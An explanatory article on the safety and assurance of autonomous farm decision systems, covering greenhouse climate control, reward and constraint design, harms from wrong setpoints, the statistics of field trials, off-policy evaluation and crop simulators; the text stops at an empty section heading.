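# Safety and assurance of autonomous decision systems in farming: scarce data, slow feedback and the use of expert knowledge

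## What does a farm decision system decide, and what harm can it do?

A farm decision system is software that chooses management actions on a farm, such as how warm to keep a greenhouse, when to irrigate, how much nitrogen to spread, and how hard to run the fans in a barn. Some systems only advise a grower. Others send their choices straight to the equipment with little or no human approval, so a bad choice can affect the crop before anyone has checked it.

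The second kind is best established in greenhouses, where computers already run the heating and vents. Since 2018, teams in Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* have grown cucumbers, cherry tomatoes and lettuce with algorithms in charge. The vendor Blue Radix claims in *Blue Radix wins AgTech Breakthrough award for automation solution of the year* that more than 100 vegetable-growing sites use its Crop Controller. According to HortiDaily's *Regaining control through autonomous growing*, the product re-plans climate and irrigation every hour for the next three days. These figures come from the seller, and the grower still sets the strategy. *AGROS II*, a Wageningen University & Research project that runs through 2026 and 2027, describes a greenhouse without grower intervention as a long-term goal. Open fields are further behind. *Autonomous field management*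 (Gackstetter, von Bloh and colleagues, 2023) found no fully autonomous crop management in farming practice.

### One day in a greenhouse

*GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) gives a set of ordinary control rules for a simulated tomato greenhouse, and these give a fair picture of what such software does all day. On a March day when it is 7 °C outside, the lamps are on before dawn, because the rules run them from midnight to 18:00, and a blackout screen covers the glass. A thermal screen is also shut, because at night it closes whenever the outside air is below 10 °C. After sunrise that threshold drops to 5 °C, so the thermal screen opens. The lamps go off if the sunlight outside exceeds 400 watts per square metre.

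Heating comes on when the air falls below 19.5 °C in the light period or 16.5 °C in the dark period. While there is light, a valve adds CO2 for photosynthesis whenever the concentration drops below 800 parts per million. The roof vents open if the air rises 5 °C above its target or the relative humidity exceeds 85%.

The 19.5 °C here is a setpoint, a target for lower-level equipment to hold. Commercial systems stack several such layers. *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025), a report by the system's vendor, describes three at a cucumber greenhouse in Ontario: a daily plan based on crop records and the weather forecast, climate setpoints every five minutes, and an older climate computer that moves the valves and vents in real time.

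The equipment then changes the air, the crop responds, the sensors report new values and the software chooses again. The air responds within minutes or hours and the crop over weeks or months, so a decision's effect on the air can be measured long before the crop response that matters for the harvest. The actions also interfere with each other. For example, opening vents to release moisture also releases heat and CO2. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) points out that heating, screens, CO2, ventilation and lighting all act on the same climate and that each fails in its own way.

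### Which decisions, and how often

*Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (Liu, Choi and Liu, 2025), a survey from the University of California, Davis, sorts the research into work on greenhouse climate, irrigation, nitrogen, crop choice and planting date. Livestock ventilation poses the same kind of decision problem, and *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy* (2026) proposes predictive climate control for cattle fattening barns.

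| Task | What the software chooses | How often | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse climate | Heating, CO2, ventilation, lighting | Every few minutes to hourly | More yield for less cost, or a temperature band at least cost |
| Irrigation | When to water and how much | Hourly or daily | Soil moisture within a band, or yield against water cost |
| Nitrogen | Dose and date of fertiliser | A few times a season | Yield against cost, sometimes with less leaching |
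| Planting date, crop or variety | One option from a short list | Once | Yield |
| Livestock ventilation | Fans, air inlets, heating | More or less continuously | Safe temperature and air at low energy cost |

How often a decision is made matters for safety because it determines how soon a mistake can be corrected. The software can replace a poor heating setpoint five minutes later, but a poor planting date can't be corrected until the next year. Mistakes in frequent decisions can still cause serious harm. In a poultry house, the wrong temperature can raise first-week chick mortality from 0.7% to 14%, according to *Algorithm for Autonomous Management of a Poultry Farm by a Cyber-Physical System*.

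### Policies, rewards and simulators

The controller is the part of a farm decision system that turns observations into actions, and its policy is the rule it follows to do so. The rules for the March day are a policy written by hand. Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

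This takes a great many trials, and a real greenhouse produces only a few crops a year. Developers therefore do the training in a simulator, a program that computes how the greenhouse and the plants would respond. Its core is a crop model, a set of equations for growth, water and nutrients, with parameters that researchers have fitted to field data. One widely used example is the Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer (DSSAT). *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022) used it to train policies for nitrogen and irrigation. The greenhouse simulator of van Laatum and colleagues has 28 state variables and 208 parameters and runs in five-minute steps. A digital twin also uses measurements from one real greenhouse to keep the model matched to it. Wageningen University & Research is testing both approaches on cucumbers, with one crop managed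 by a digital twin and another by an algorithm trained on thousands of simulated crops.

The reward must define a good season in numbers. Van Laatum and colleagues reward the policy for fruit growth since the last step, valued at €1.60 per kilogram, minus the cost of CO2, heating and lamps. They then subtract a penalty that grows with the distance outside set bands: 15 to 34 °C, 300 to 1,600 parts per million of CO2, and 50 to 85% relative humidity. The penalties are there because a policy rewarded only for profit could create extreme humidity if the model leaves out the damage that humidity does to the crop, and setting them requires knowing about that damage beforehand.

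### The decision problem in symbols

Liu and colleagues write the whole task as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard form for decisions that follow one another under uncertainty. The state s is the condition of the greenhouse and crop, and the action a is what the controller does. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of each next state s′ given the present state and action. In practice nobody knows P for a real crop. R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The task is to find the policy π that does the following, where E stands for the average over all the ways the season could go:

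maximise J_R = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to J_C = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ ω

and C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ε at every step t

The discount factor, γ, strongly affects how much weight a decision system gives to profit at harvest. A 40-day lettuce crop with hourly decisions has 960 steps. At the first step, a euro of profit at harvest counts for less than a hundredth of a cent if γ = 0.99, but 38 cents if γ = 0.999.

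The second line is a cumulative constraint, which limits a total over the season. C is the amount used at each step, for instance kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and ω is the cap. Discounting makes late doses count for less. At γ = 0.99 per week, 80 kg in week 20 counts as only 65 kg, so a cap in real kilograms needs γ = 1 for this sum. Liu and colleagues allow a separate discount factor for costs. The cap also applies to the average across seasons, so a policy that spreads 100 kg in half of all seasons and 200 kg in the rest satisfies a cap of 150 kg even though it exceeds 150 kg half the time.

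The third line is an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step. For a minimum temperature of 15 °C, C is 15 minus the air temperature and ε is zero. A policy must satisfy constraints of either kind, whereas it may incur the penalties in the greenhouse reward above if the extra fruit outweighs them.

On a farm, the controller mostly can't observe the state, though all of this assumes that it can. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) lists a simulated tomato plant's buffer of stored carbohydrate among its model's state variables, but a thermometer and a CO2 sensor can't measure that buffer in a real plant. Tran reports that the Ontario project rarely had reliable records of canopy development, stress or root mass. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in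 which the controller receives an observation that covers only part of s, so two crops in different condition can produce the same observation. Some of the gap exists because measurement costs money, so *To Measure or Not* (2025) treats measurement as an action with a price. The Davis survey mentions partial observability but leaves out the mathematics, so its formulas describe an easier problem than the one a grower has.

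### When the decision is wrong

A farm decision system can do harm even when every pump, fan and heater works, because the software can send them the wrong number. This differs from a failure of machine safety, such as a driverless tractor hitting a farmhand. Real accidents often involve both equipment faults and bad settings. In Leicestershire in May 2020, the air inlets of a shed with about 50,000 chickens closed for a scheduled rest period, and a mechanical or electrical fault kept the other ventilation system from opening. An alarm that should have sounded at 27 °C was set to 37 °C, and 27,249 birds were dead by the time staff knew, Infosecurity Magazine reports. In the Dutch village of Maarheeze, a power cut alone suffocated some 2,100 pigs (DutchNews.nl, 2019), and a better decision policy would not have saved them. The manufacturer Big Dutchman lists both faulty settings and breakdowns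 as causes of substantial damage in livestock buildings, and tells owners to install an independent alarm.

None of these cases is reported to have involved a learned policy, but they show how little time there is to respond to a problem in an animal house. Crops in a closed greenhouse on a hot day are also at risk, though the grower usually has longer to respond.

Nutrient runoff is slower and easier to miss. Nitrogen that the crop does not take up can wash out of the soil as nitrate and harm the water downstream, while the farm loses only the price of the fertiliser. A reward based on yield and cost therefore barely reflects this harm. Some of the nitrogen studies that Liu and colleagues tabulate include leaching in the objective, while others include only yield and cost.

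A farm decision system could also misuse pesticides and slowly damage soil. Researchers writing in The Conversation worry that autonomous systems might favour short-term yield and apply too much herbicide, pesticide and fertiliser, or send commands to sprayers based on erroneous sensor data. They also worry that if many farms run the same algorithm on the same crop, one badly calibrated model will give the wrong dose on all of them in the same week. The incidents they cite are cyberattacks on food companies, such as the $11 million ransomware attack on the meatpacker JBS, so the warning about bad doses is a forecast. They want ecologists involved in the design, and they want the systems tried in supervised "digital sandboxes" before wide release. Gackstetter and colleagues say site-specific dosing can cut nitrogen fertiliser by up to 45% on grain crops, but a system that removes every weed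 all the time would make biodiversity loss worse. The outcome depends on the objective people set for the system.

Workers are also at risk, mainly from toxic gas in the air. MPR News (2018) reported that hydrogen sulfide from stirred manure killed about 50 pigs near Sauk Centre, Minnesota, and that two workers were hospitalized after opening the barn's curtains to ventilate it. *Online Design Aid for Evaluating Manure Pit Ventilation Systems* cites an analysis of 77 deaths around livestock manure storage in the United States from 1975 to 2004. Software did not cause these incidents, but a ventilation policy that saves energy and keeps pigs comfortable may include no term for the safety of people who enter the barn.

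### Assurance, and the knowledge people build in

Assurance means giving others good grounds to believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the hope for assuring farm decision systems rests on human-designed knowledge, meaning whatever people put into a controller rather than leave it to learn. This can be a crop model, growers' rules, hard limits, extra terms in the reward, or recorded demonstrations by skilled growers. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), a climate-control platform for indoor growing, uses hard limits. At its third level of autonomy, the software may move the temperature up to 2 °C either side of the grower's recipe and change the irrigation volume by up to 20%. It may not change day length or the switch from one growth stage to the next, because those affect the plants irreversibly. In Ontario, Tran built growers' rules of thumb and biological limits into the policy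 to keep its actions within reasonable bounds when nobody could measure the state of the crop.

The Davis survey makes the general case for this approach, starting from four difficulties:

- **Complexity.** No list of states can cover every plant and all its surroundings, so a controller will meet conditions that its training never included. Simulators leave things out as well, and a policy that does well in one may do worse on a real crop. That difference is the simulation-to-field gap.
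- **Constraints and safety.** Some actions ruin a crop or a building for good, which makes free experimentation on a working farm unacceptable.
- **Slow growth.** Apples begin to form in spring and ripen in autumn. Data are scarce, and the result of a decision may take months to appear.
- **Human interaction.** People work with these decisions and eat the produce, and Liu and colleagues doubt that growers will grant full autonomy to software that cannot explain its choices.

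The survey lists eleven families of methods for addressing these challenges. Most address complexity or slow growth, by getting more out of each trial or by running trials in a model. Explainable learning and combining different kinds of data address the human side. Only two methods address constraints and safety, constrained reinforcement learning and learning from demonstrations, and both depend on people to supply the knowledge. According to the survey, the first needs a lot of data when the limits are cumulative, and the second takes human effort and carries over less well to new conditions. Farming is short of both the data and the skilled growers that these methods need.

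The survey also has little direct evidence. Its only worked case is a simulated lettuce competition in which its authors placed second among 46 teams. Nearly all its remedies are ways to build a controller, and it contains little about how to check the finished one.

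## Why is it so hard to show that a farm controller works?

The obvious way to test a controller is to compare harvests from crops it runs with harvests from crops growers run. Each harvest gives only one result, which arrives months after most of the decisions behind it and reflects a mix of weather, soil and variety that may not recur. Testers also need to find out both whether the controller does better than the grower on average and whether it occasionally ruins a crop, and these questions need very different amounts of data.

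### Most situations go untested

The right action on a farm depends heavily on the place and the year. *Establishing the precision and robustness of farmers' crop experiments* (Marchant, Rudolph and colleagues, 2019) cites a 4-hectare wheat trial within which the best nitrogen rate varied by more than 100 kg per hectare. *Rationale for field-specific on-farm precision experimentation* (Hegedus and Maxwell, 2022) concludes that management needs to be specific to each field and each point in time. If that is right, a controller's good season on one field is weak evidence that it will work on the field next door.

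The number of cases to test grows quickly because each case includes the controller's past actions. Suppose a controller picks one of seven nitrogen doses each week for ten weeks. There are then 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible fertiliser histories, even if the weather and soil stay the same. Most of these histories differ too little to matter, and a good policy should work across similar ones, but testers can't assume that a given policy does.

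Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, checked this in crop simulators. They trained policies on 4, 8 or 16 crops and tested them on four others. In a separate test, they trained policies in normal weather and ran them in drought, wet, hot and cold years. The baseline used no fertiliser or irrigation. A neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, earned less than this baseline on average, both on the crops it had trained on and on the new ones.

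A second policy, a small language model that reads the farm's data as text and reasons before it acts, did much better. It beat the network by the equivalent of 1.25 to 1.84 tonnes of yield per hectare in the crop tests and stayed ahead in all four kinds of unusual weather, though its gains were uneven across the new crops. So policies can cope with conditions they have never met, at least in simulation. The network's result is more useful for planning a trial, because only the comparison with doing nothing exposed the problem. On a real farm without a comparison plot, the crop might have looked healthy and people would have credited the controller.

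Convenient test sites also bias results. *Reproducibility and external validity of on-farm experimental research in Africa* reports that African research stations were often on good soils, and that agronomists found they couldn't rely on the stations' results in farmers' fields. Similarly, a controller that works well in a research institute's new greenhouse may work less well in an older one.

### Much of the crop's condition is out of sight

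Whatever the controller can't observe is usually hidden from the person testing it too. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) present a simulator in *WOFOSTGym* that tracks 203 features of the crop and soil and seven of the weather, and they note that most of these can't be observed directly in the real world. In their experiments the policy normally receives 13 features, and even these include subsoil nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, which a farmer would have to sample.

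*To Measure or Not*, the Wageningen study that assigns a cost to each measurement, gives some idea of what the missing information is worth. It simulates unirrigated winter wheat in the Netherlands. In each of 47 weeks, the controller chooses a nitrogen dose between 0 and 60 kg per hectare, up to a seasonal cap of 200 kg, and decides which of five crop and soil features to measure. It receives the weather and the crop's development stage at no cost.

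The controller's measurements are priced in kilograms of wheat. Leaf area and soil moisture cost 5 each because sensors can measure them. Soil nitrogen and the crop's nitrogen uptake cost 20 each, and biomass costs 25. The researchers added a sixth measurement, random noise priced at 10, to test whether the controller would learn not to buy it. They trained the controller on odd-numbered years from 1990 to 2022, tested it on even-numbered ones, and repeated the experiment ten times.

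| What the controller could observe | Median yield, t/ha | Interquartile range, t/ha |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, every week | 7.86 | 0.96 |
| Any measurement, free | 7.86 | 0.97 |
| Any measurement at a flat price of 10 | 7.59 | 1.17 |
| Any measurement at realistic prices | 7.46 | 1.09 |
| Any measurement at a price of 60 | 6.63 | 4.35 |
| Weather and development stage only | 7.21 | 3.82 |
| No controller: three equal doses on fixed dates | 7.30 | 1.09 |

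At realistic prices, the controller measured leaf area about five and a half times a season, soil moisture about five times, and each of the others less than once. It rarely measured the noise, which it had measured as often as everything else when measurements were free. Its median yield beat the fixed schedule by 160 kg per hectare, but by the study's averages the measurements cost about 77 kg of wheat, roughly half of that advantage.

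For validation, the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the results, matters more than the median. Removing all the crop and soil measurements lowered the median by only 8% but quadrupled that spread. A trial that compared typical yields would have missed most of the damage, and a trial of three or four seasons could easily have included only good seasons.

The real problem is harder than the simulated one because the study assumes exact, immediate readings, whereas soil samples have to go to a laboratory and the results contain some error. The study also leaves out pests and diseases, which a controller may be unable to detect from leaf area and soil moisture.

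Farms also differ in which sensors they have. When Gui and colleagues withheld four of the 15 readings in one of their tasks, the standard neural network could not run, because its input layer has a fixed size. Developers can retrain it on the remaining 11 readings, but this produces a new policy that the old test results don't cover.

### A thousand decisions and one profit figure

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later result. Solow and colleagues point out that the long wait for a harvest makes this harder.

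Two 40-day lettuce crops, each with nearly 1,000 hourly settings, might earn €8.00 and €7.60 per square metre. If the controller kept the nights warmer in the first crop, but also dosed CO2 differently and ran the lamps on different days, and the weather was different too, the grower can't tell from the results which of several hundred differences caused the 40-cent gap. Even if the effects simply added up, each crop would give only one equation with about a thousand unknowns. In practice the effects also interact. A warm night may help a crop that had plenty of light the day before and harm one that did not.

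Reinforcement learning deals with this by repetition. Over many thousands of simulated crops, helpful decisions turn up a little more often in the profitable ones. When even simulated crops are scarce, developers have to tune fewer values. In the lettuce competition, Liu and colleagues could run the final simulator only 200 times, so they did not try to judge each hour's decisions. Instead, they used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results of all previous trials to pick the next one. They tuned about a dozen numbers, such as the day temperature, the night temperature and the hours of lamplight, which stayed fixed for the whole crop. With a dozen unknowns instead of a thousand, 200 profit figures were enough to come second, but the resulting policy could barely react to what the plants were doing.

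Simulators often make the problem easier than it is on a farm. In *To Measure or Not*, the controller's weekly reward includes the grain weight the crop gained that week, which the program can compute exactly. A farmer can't weigh the growing grain of a whole field every week. A policy can learn from weekly feedback in the simulator, but the people who check it on a real field have to wait for the harvest. If the harvest is bad, they may not be able to tell which decision caused it, and then they can't be sure they have fixed the problem.

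### How many seasons would a test need?

Some illustrative arithmetic shows the scale of the difficulty, starting with average performance. Suppose researchers want to know whether plots under the controller yield 5% more than plots under a grower. The answer depends on how much plots differ anyway, which agronomists express as the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. If δ is the difference to detect, each arm of the trial needs about this many plots:

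n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (CV/δ)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* reports that 70% and 80% are both common targets in field trials. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. With a CV of 10% and a difference of 5%, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63 plots per arm. Detecting a difference of 2.5% takes about 251 plots per arm.

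A CV of 10% is near the low end of what field researchers expect for yield. *Accounting for variation in designing greenhouse experiments* found a CV of 20 to 30% for total plant area on day 51, which raises the sample needed to detect a 5% difference to between 251 and 565 plants per arm. But a climate controller acts on a whole compartment, so 500 plants in the same compartment give only one independent result about the controller.

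Using a CV from another trial is also risky. Taylor, Payton and Raun found that the CV falls as the mean yield rises, so a figure from a productive research station may be too low for an ordinary farm.

The same formula shows why nobody can work out from real harvests alone how much each decision contributed to the final profit (the credit assignment problem). If one hourly decision changes the profit by 0.1%, and profits vary by 10% for other reasons, isolating that decision's effect would take about 157,000 crops in each arm of a trial.

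Rare disasters need a different calculation. Say that a failure means losing more than half the crop, and that its true probability in any season is p. The chance of n independent seasons without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Thirty seasons without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such seasons, or roughly 475 seasons if one failure occurs. Even 1% is a lenient standard, because a grower who runs that risk every year for 30 years has a 26% chance of at least one ruined crop.

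Thirty farms could supply the 300 seasons needed in ten years only if their results were independent. Farms in the same region share weather, and those running the same software also share its mistakes. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of farms and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 farms and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, so the 30 farms provide about as much information as three independent ones. Gathering the equivalent of 300 independent seasons would therefore take roughly a century.

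| Correlation between farms (assumed) | Years to reach 300 effective seasons, 30 farms | The same with 300 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 97 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 151 |

At a correlation of 0.3 (right-hand column), ten times as many farms save only six years, because the effective number of farms can never exceed 1/ρ. Farms in different climates would help far more, because they would lower the correlation.

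The century is a rough figure, both because the 0.3 is an assumption and because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, which behaves differently from a count of zero disasters. If failures come from blocked drippers or dead sensors, they occur more or less independently across farms, and ten years may be about right. But if the controller fails only in a kind of summer that comes once in 20 years, and then fails everywhere, thirty farms running for ten years would have a 60% chance of never meeting that summer. Their 300 seasons without a failure would then show almost nothing about how the controller handles it. Correlation between yields in ordinary years is a poor guide to which case applies.

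The calculation also assumes that the policy and the climate stay the same throughout. Vendors update software many times in a century, and each substantial update weakens the case for counting earlier seasons as evidence.

### Randomised strips in farmers' fields

Evidence about average performance is much easier to collect. Researchers can load a map of randomised fertiliser rates into a farm machine's computer, let GPS switch the rate from plot to plot, and read the results off the harvester's yield monitor. *The economic performances of different trial designs in on-farm precision experimentation* describes one such experiment on a 58.8-hectare Illinois cornfield in 2020, in which the machine operator "just drives". The project behind it has run more than a hundred of these trials in eight US states, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, according to *NC1210*, an entry in the NIMSS database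 of American agricultural research.

Most of these trials are designed to find the best nitrogen rate. The Precision Nitrogen Project comes closer to testing a farm decision system. According to *Leveraging digital agriculture for on-farm testing of technologies*, the project has run randomised trials of nitrogen technologies on commercial fields since 2020, which allow a fair comparison between a technology's recommendation and the grower's own.

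In *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial*, Cao, Rakshit and colleagues (2026) simulated such trials on a field with patchy fertility to find how small a yield gain they could detect. Each strip was 30 metres wide and received one of three nitrogen rates. With four 500-metre strips per rate, a trial had an 80% chance of detecting a yield gain of 4.9%. Four strips can do the job for which the simple formula required 63 plots because each strip averages over a large area and the analysis uses neighbouring strips to estimate local fertility. Without that spatial correction, the smallest detectable gain was 8.4%.

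A trial's layout also affects how small a gain it can detect. On the same area of land, a trial with twelve short strips per rate could detect a gain of 2.4%, while one with three strips per rate, each four times as long, could only detect gains of at least 6.4%.

A harvester records hundreds of yield values along each strip, but the strip received one treatment, so it counts as one result, just as the greenhouse compartment does. Treating every value as a separate result can easily create false confidence. When Cao and colleagues did this in trials where the fertiliser had no effect, they still found an effect in 32 to 40% of the trials.

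Repeating the treatments in the same order across the field can also cause false alarms, because the order can line up with a natural gradient in the soil. The false alarm rate reached up to 23%, depending on the analysis. Randomising the order kept error rates close to their stated level for most of the reasonable analyses, though it didn't make the estimates more precise.

Marchant and colleagues examined six experiments on British farms and concluded that repeated strips can estimate a yield difference with a standard error under 0.1 tonnes per hectare. That is enough to detect a difference of about 3.5% in an 8-tonne wheat crop. Farmers often prefer to split a field in two, but then a trend in the soil can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Harvesters also add errors, because the yield reading takes up to about 15 seconds to settle at the start of each row. In some experiments,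 faults in the data removed much of the precision that the design should have given.

Still, any of these designs is better than comparing one year with the next. *Physiology-informed UAV multispectral estimation of tobacco leaf nitrogen nutrition index* compares a field's 2024 crop, grown with drone-guided nitrogen, with the same field's 2023 crop, grown under conventional management. The researchers rightly decline to treat the difference as strictly causal, since a change in the weather could have produced it.

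Strips have two limits as a test of controllers. They suit nitrogen and some irrigation, but a greenhouse trial needs separate compartments to keep different climates apart, and real trials have had only a handful of compartments. More importantly, strips measure how a controller performs on average in one field in one year. All twelve strips in a field go through the same drought, and even a hundred would add almost nothing to the number of independent seasons, which limits what anyone can claim about rare disasters.

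### More crops a year, and earlier signs

Fast-growing crops ease the shortage of seasons. A 40-day lettuce crop fits about nine times into a year, so 30 greenhouses complete 270 crops annually. If the correlation within each round of planting is 0.3 and successive rounds are independent, those crops amount to about 28 effective seasons a year, which cuts the century to about 11 years. Staggering the plantings helps a little more, because crops that start on different dates are at different ages when a heatwave hits, but two lettuce crops planted a week apart still share 33 of their 40 days. Wheat and maize have one planting window a year, and apples can't be staggered at all.

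Plant breeders have faced a similar choice for decades. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* reports that classic studies of how to allocate a fixed number of plots favoured as many locations and years as possible, even with a single plot of each variety at each location. Cao and colleagues' advice to add strips within a field serves a different purpose. More strips give a more reliable result for that field and season, while more locations and years show whether the result holds in other fields and seasons, which a vendor selling one controller to many farms needs to know.

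Another way to save time is to judge the controller by a measurement taken before harvest. A common choice is the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), which compares how strongly a crop reflects near-infrared and visible light. It runs from −1 to 1 and rises towards 1 as green leaves cover the ground. An aircraft can map NDVI across a whole field in pixels under 10 centimetres wide, without the delays and errors of a harvester. Marchant and colleagues use it to see whether a treatment has sped up or slowed the growth of ground cover, but they caution that NDVI doesn't relate directly to final yield or profit.

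That caution applies more strongly to a controller than to a fertiliser trial. Nitrogen tends to make leaves greener whether or not it ends up in the grain, so a policy that overfeeds the crop could score well on NDVI all spring and then lose money and pollute the groundwater. To rely on the index in place of harvest measurements, researchers would need trials that record both under that policy, and those trials take full seasons.

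Early signs are more convincing as warnings of a fault than as evidence that a controller works. Air temperature in a greenhouse shows within the hour whether the equipment is holding its setpoints, and a sudden fall in NDVI shows that something has gone wrong, but neither shows that the setpoints were right. Early readings also don't replace data from more seasons, because all the farms whose NDVI researchers measure in May have had the same spring.

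### Estimating a new policy from old records

Many farms and greenhouses have years of logged decisions and results. Off-policy evaluation uses these logs to estimate how well a new policy would have done, even though a different policy, usually a human grower's, produced the data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) recommends this method particularly where a controlled experiment would be impractical or unethical.

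Scoring recommendations against recorded yields works best for a single decision in a trial that compared several options. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) uses field trials in which each block of land received several fertiliser treatments. The researchers subtract the recommended treatment's yield from the best yield in the same block, and call the difference the regret. Both yields were measured, so nobody has to guess what would have happened. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) does something similar with randomised corn trials in the United States.

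In the first of these studies, several treatments often gave nearly the same yield, so even in this favourable case a mediocre recommender can have a small regret. The researchers therefore also score how well each method identifies the whole set of near-best treatments, from which a farmer can pick one that uses less nitrogen.

Ordinary farm records contain only what the grower actually did. The standard way round this is importance sampling, which gives each past season a weight according to how likely the new policy would have been to make the same decisions:

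w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)]

Here π_old is the grower's policy, π_new is the policy being evaluated, and T is the number of decisions in the season. The estimate is the average of w times profit over all the recorded seasons. Suppose a grower tosses a coin to decide whether to irrigate, and the new policy always irrigates. With one decision per season, w is 2 for the seasons in which the grower irrigated and 0 for the others, which gives a good estimate from about half the data.

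Matching seasons become rare as the number of decisions grows, because the probabilities of matching each decision multiply. With three decisions, only one season in eight matches the new policy throughout, and that season gets a weight of eight. With 20 decisions, about one season in a million matches. A new policy that nearly always agrees with the grower has the same problem, but only after many more decisions. If it makes the same choice 99% of the time, only about one record in 15,500 matches throughout a 40-day lettuce crop with 960 hourly decisions.

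Policies that keep some randomness do better, but their advantage shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the grower chooses between two options with equal probability and the new policy chooses one of them 60% of the time. Each decision then multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04, and the effective number of records is the actual number divided by that average. Of 100 recorded seasons, about 89 effectively remain after three decisions, 46 after 20, and 16 after 47, the number of weekly decisions in the wheat study. After 960 decisions, effectively none remain. A farm with a good archive might therefore get a usable estimate for three fertiliser dates a year, but the same method applied to hourly heating would give a meaningless number.

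Growers rarely choose their actions at random. If a grower has never let the night temperature fall below 16.5 °C, the records contain nothing about 14 °C, and the formula would divide by zero. Growers also respond to things that no sensor logs. If someone waters more after noticing wilted leaves, the records will link extra water with poor crops, and in a naive analysis the watering will appear to have done the harm.

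Medicine has the same problem, even though a hospital has far more data than a farm that logs one season a year. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024), a study of sepsis treatment, describes an alternative called fitted Q evaluation, which learns from the records to predict the total future reward after each state and action. This avoids the long product of weights, but the estimate can be badly wrong where the records hold few examples of the new policy's actions. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. The study uses four methods side by side because evaluation in its setting is so difficult.

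*Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (2022) addresses a narrower question that may be answerable: which of two policies would do better from a given starting point over a given number of steps, and how confident one can be in the answer. In its example, a farm manager is choosing between two irrigation policies and wants to compare yield, water use, plant stress and run-off. Stored data could be enough to make this comparison for the next ten days, but it is still difficult for a whole season.

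Farms could also make their future records much more useful at little cost. A greenhouse might choose at random between 19 and 20 °C each night, within a range the grower considers harmless, and log the probability of each choice along with the result. The records could then be used to compare later policies fairly if they stay within that range, but would provide no evidence about policies that go outside it.

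## Can a simulator stand in for the field?

Farm records hold too few seasons to evaluate a policy that makes many decisions, but a simulator can produce as many as a developer has time to run. For the tests on new crops and unusual weather, Gui and colleagues planned 12,800 simulated seasons of training per policy. These seasons are useful only if the simulated crop responds to water, nitrogen and weather roughly as a real one does. People wrote the equations and fitted the parameters that determine this response, so the simulator is itself human-designed knowledge, and its errors can pass to every policy trained in it.

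### One simulated day

Most crop models advance one day at a time, using the day's weather and the grower's actions to update the crop and soil, then starting the next day from the result. *Communication-Guided Multi-Mutation Differential Evolution for Crop Model Calibration* (2026) describes the WOFOST model in this way, with tomorrow's leaf area as a function of the leaf area on all days so far and today's conditions. Models differ in detail, but a simplified example of a May day in a wheat field, with illustrative numbers, shows the four main calculations.

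The first is development. Plants develop faster in warm weather, so the model adds up degree-days over the season, counting how far each day's mean temperature is above some base. With a base of 0 °C, a 15 °C day adds 15. The crop flowers when the total reaches a fitted threshold, say 1,000 degree-days. WOFOST uses a scale on which 1 means flowering and 2 means maturity, so the 15 °C day would move the crop forward by 0.015.

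Growth depends on how much light the leaves catch. If L is the area of leaf above each square metre of ground, the canopy intercepts about 1 − e^(−kL) of the light, where k depends on how the leaves are arranged. With L = 3 and k = 0.5, the canopy intercepts 78%. If 8 megajoules of usable light fall on each square metre in a day and each intercepted megajoule produces 3 grams of plant matter, the crop can gain 186 kg per hectare that day. The model divides this gain between roots, leaves, stems and grain in proportions that change as the crop develops.

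Soil water is a running balance. Rain and irrigation add to it, while evaporation, crop uptake and drainage below the roots reduce it. If the root zone starts the day with 80 mm of water, receives 10 mm of irrigation and loses 5 mm, it ends the day with 85 mm. Nitrogen has a similar balance. Fertiliser and decaying organic matter add nitrogen, while crop uptake, leaching and gas losses remove it. The two balances are linked because draining water carries nitrate with it.

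A shortage of water or nitrogen reduces growth. Suppose there is enough water for 80% of the potential growth on a given day and enough nitrogen for 70%. The modeller could apply only the worse shortage, which leaves 70% of the potential growth (130 kg), or multiply the two, which leaves 56% (104 kg). Under the first rule, irrigating that day adds no growth, because nitrogen is still the tighter limit. Under the second, enough water to end the shortage adds 26 kg. A policy could therefore learn to save the water in one model and use it in the other, although both rules are reasonable simplifications of the same plant.

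### How crop models became training environments

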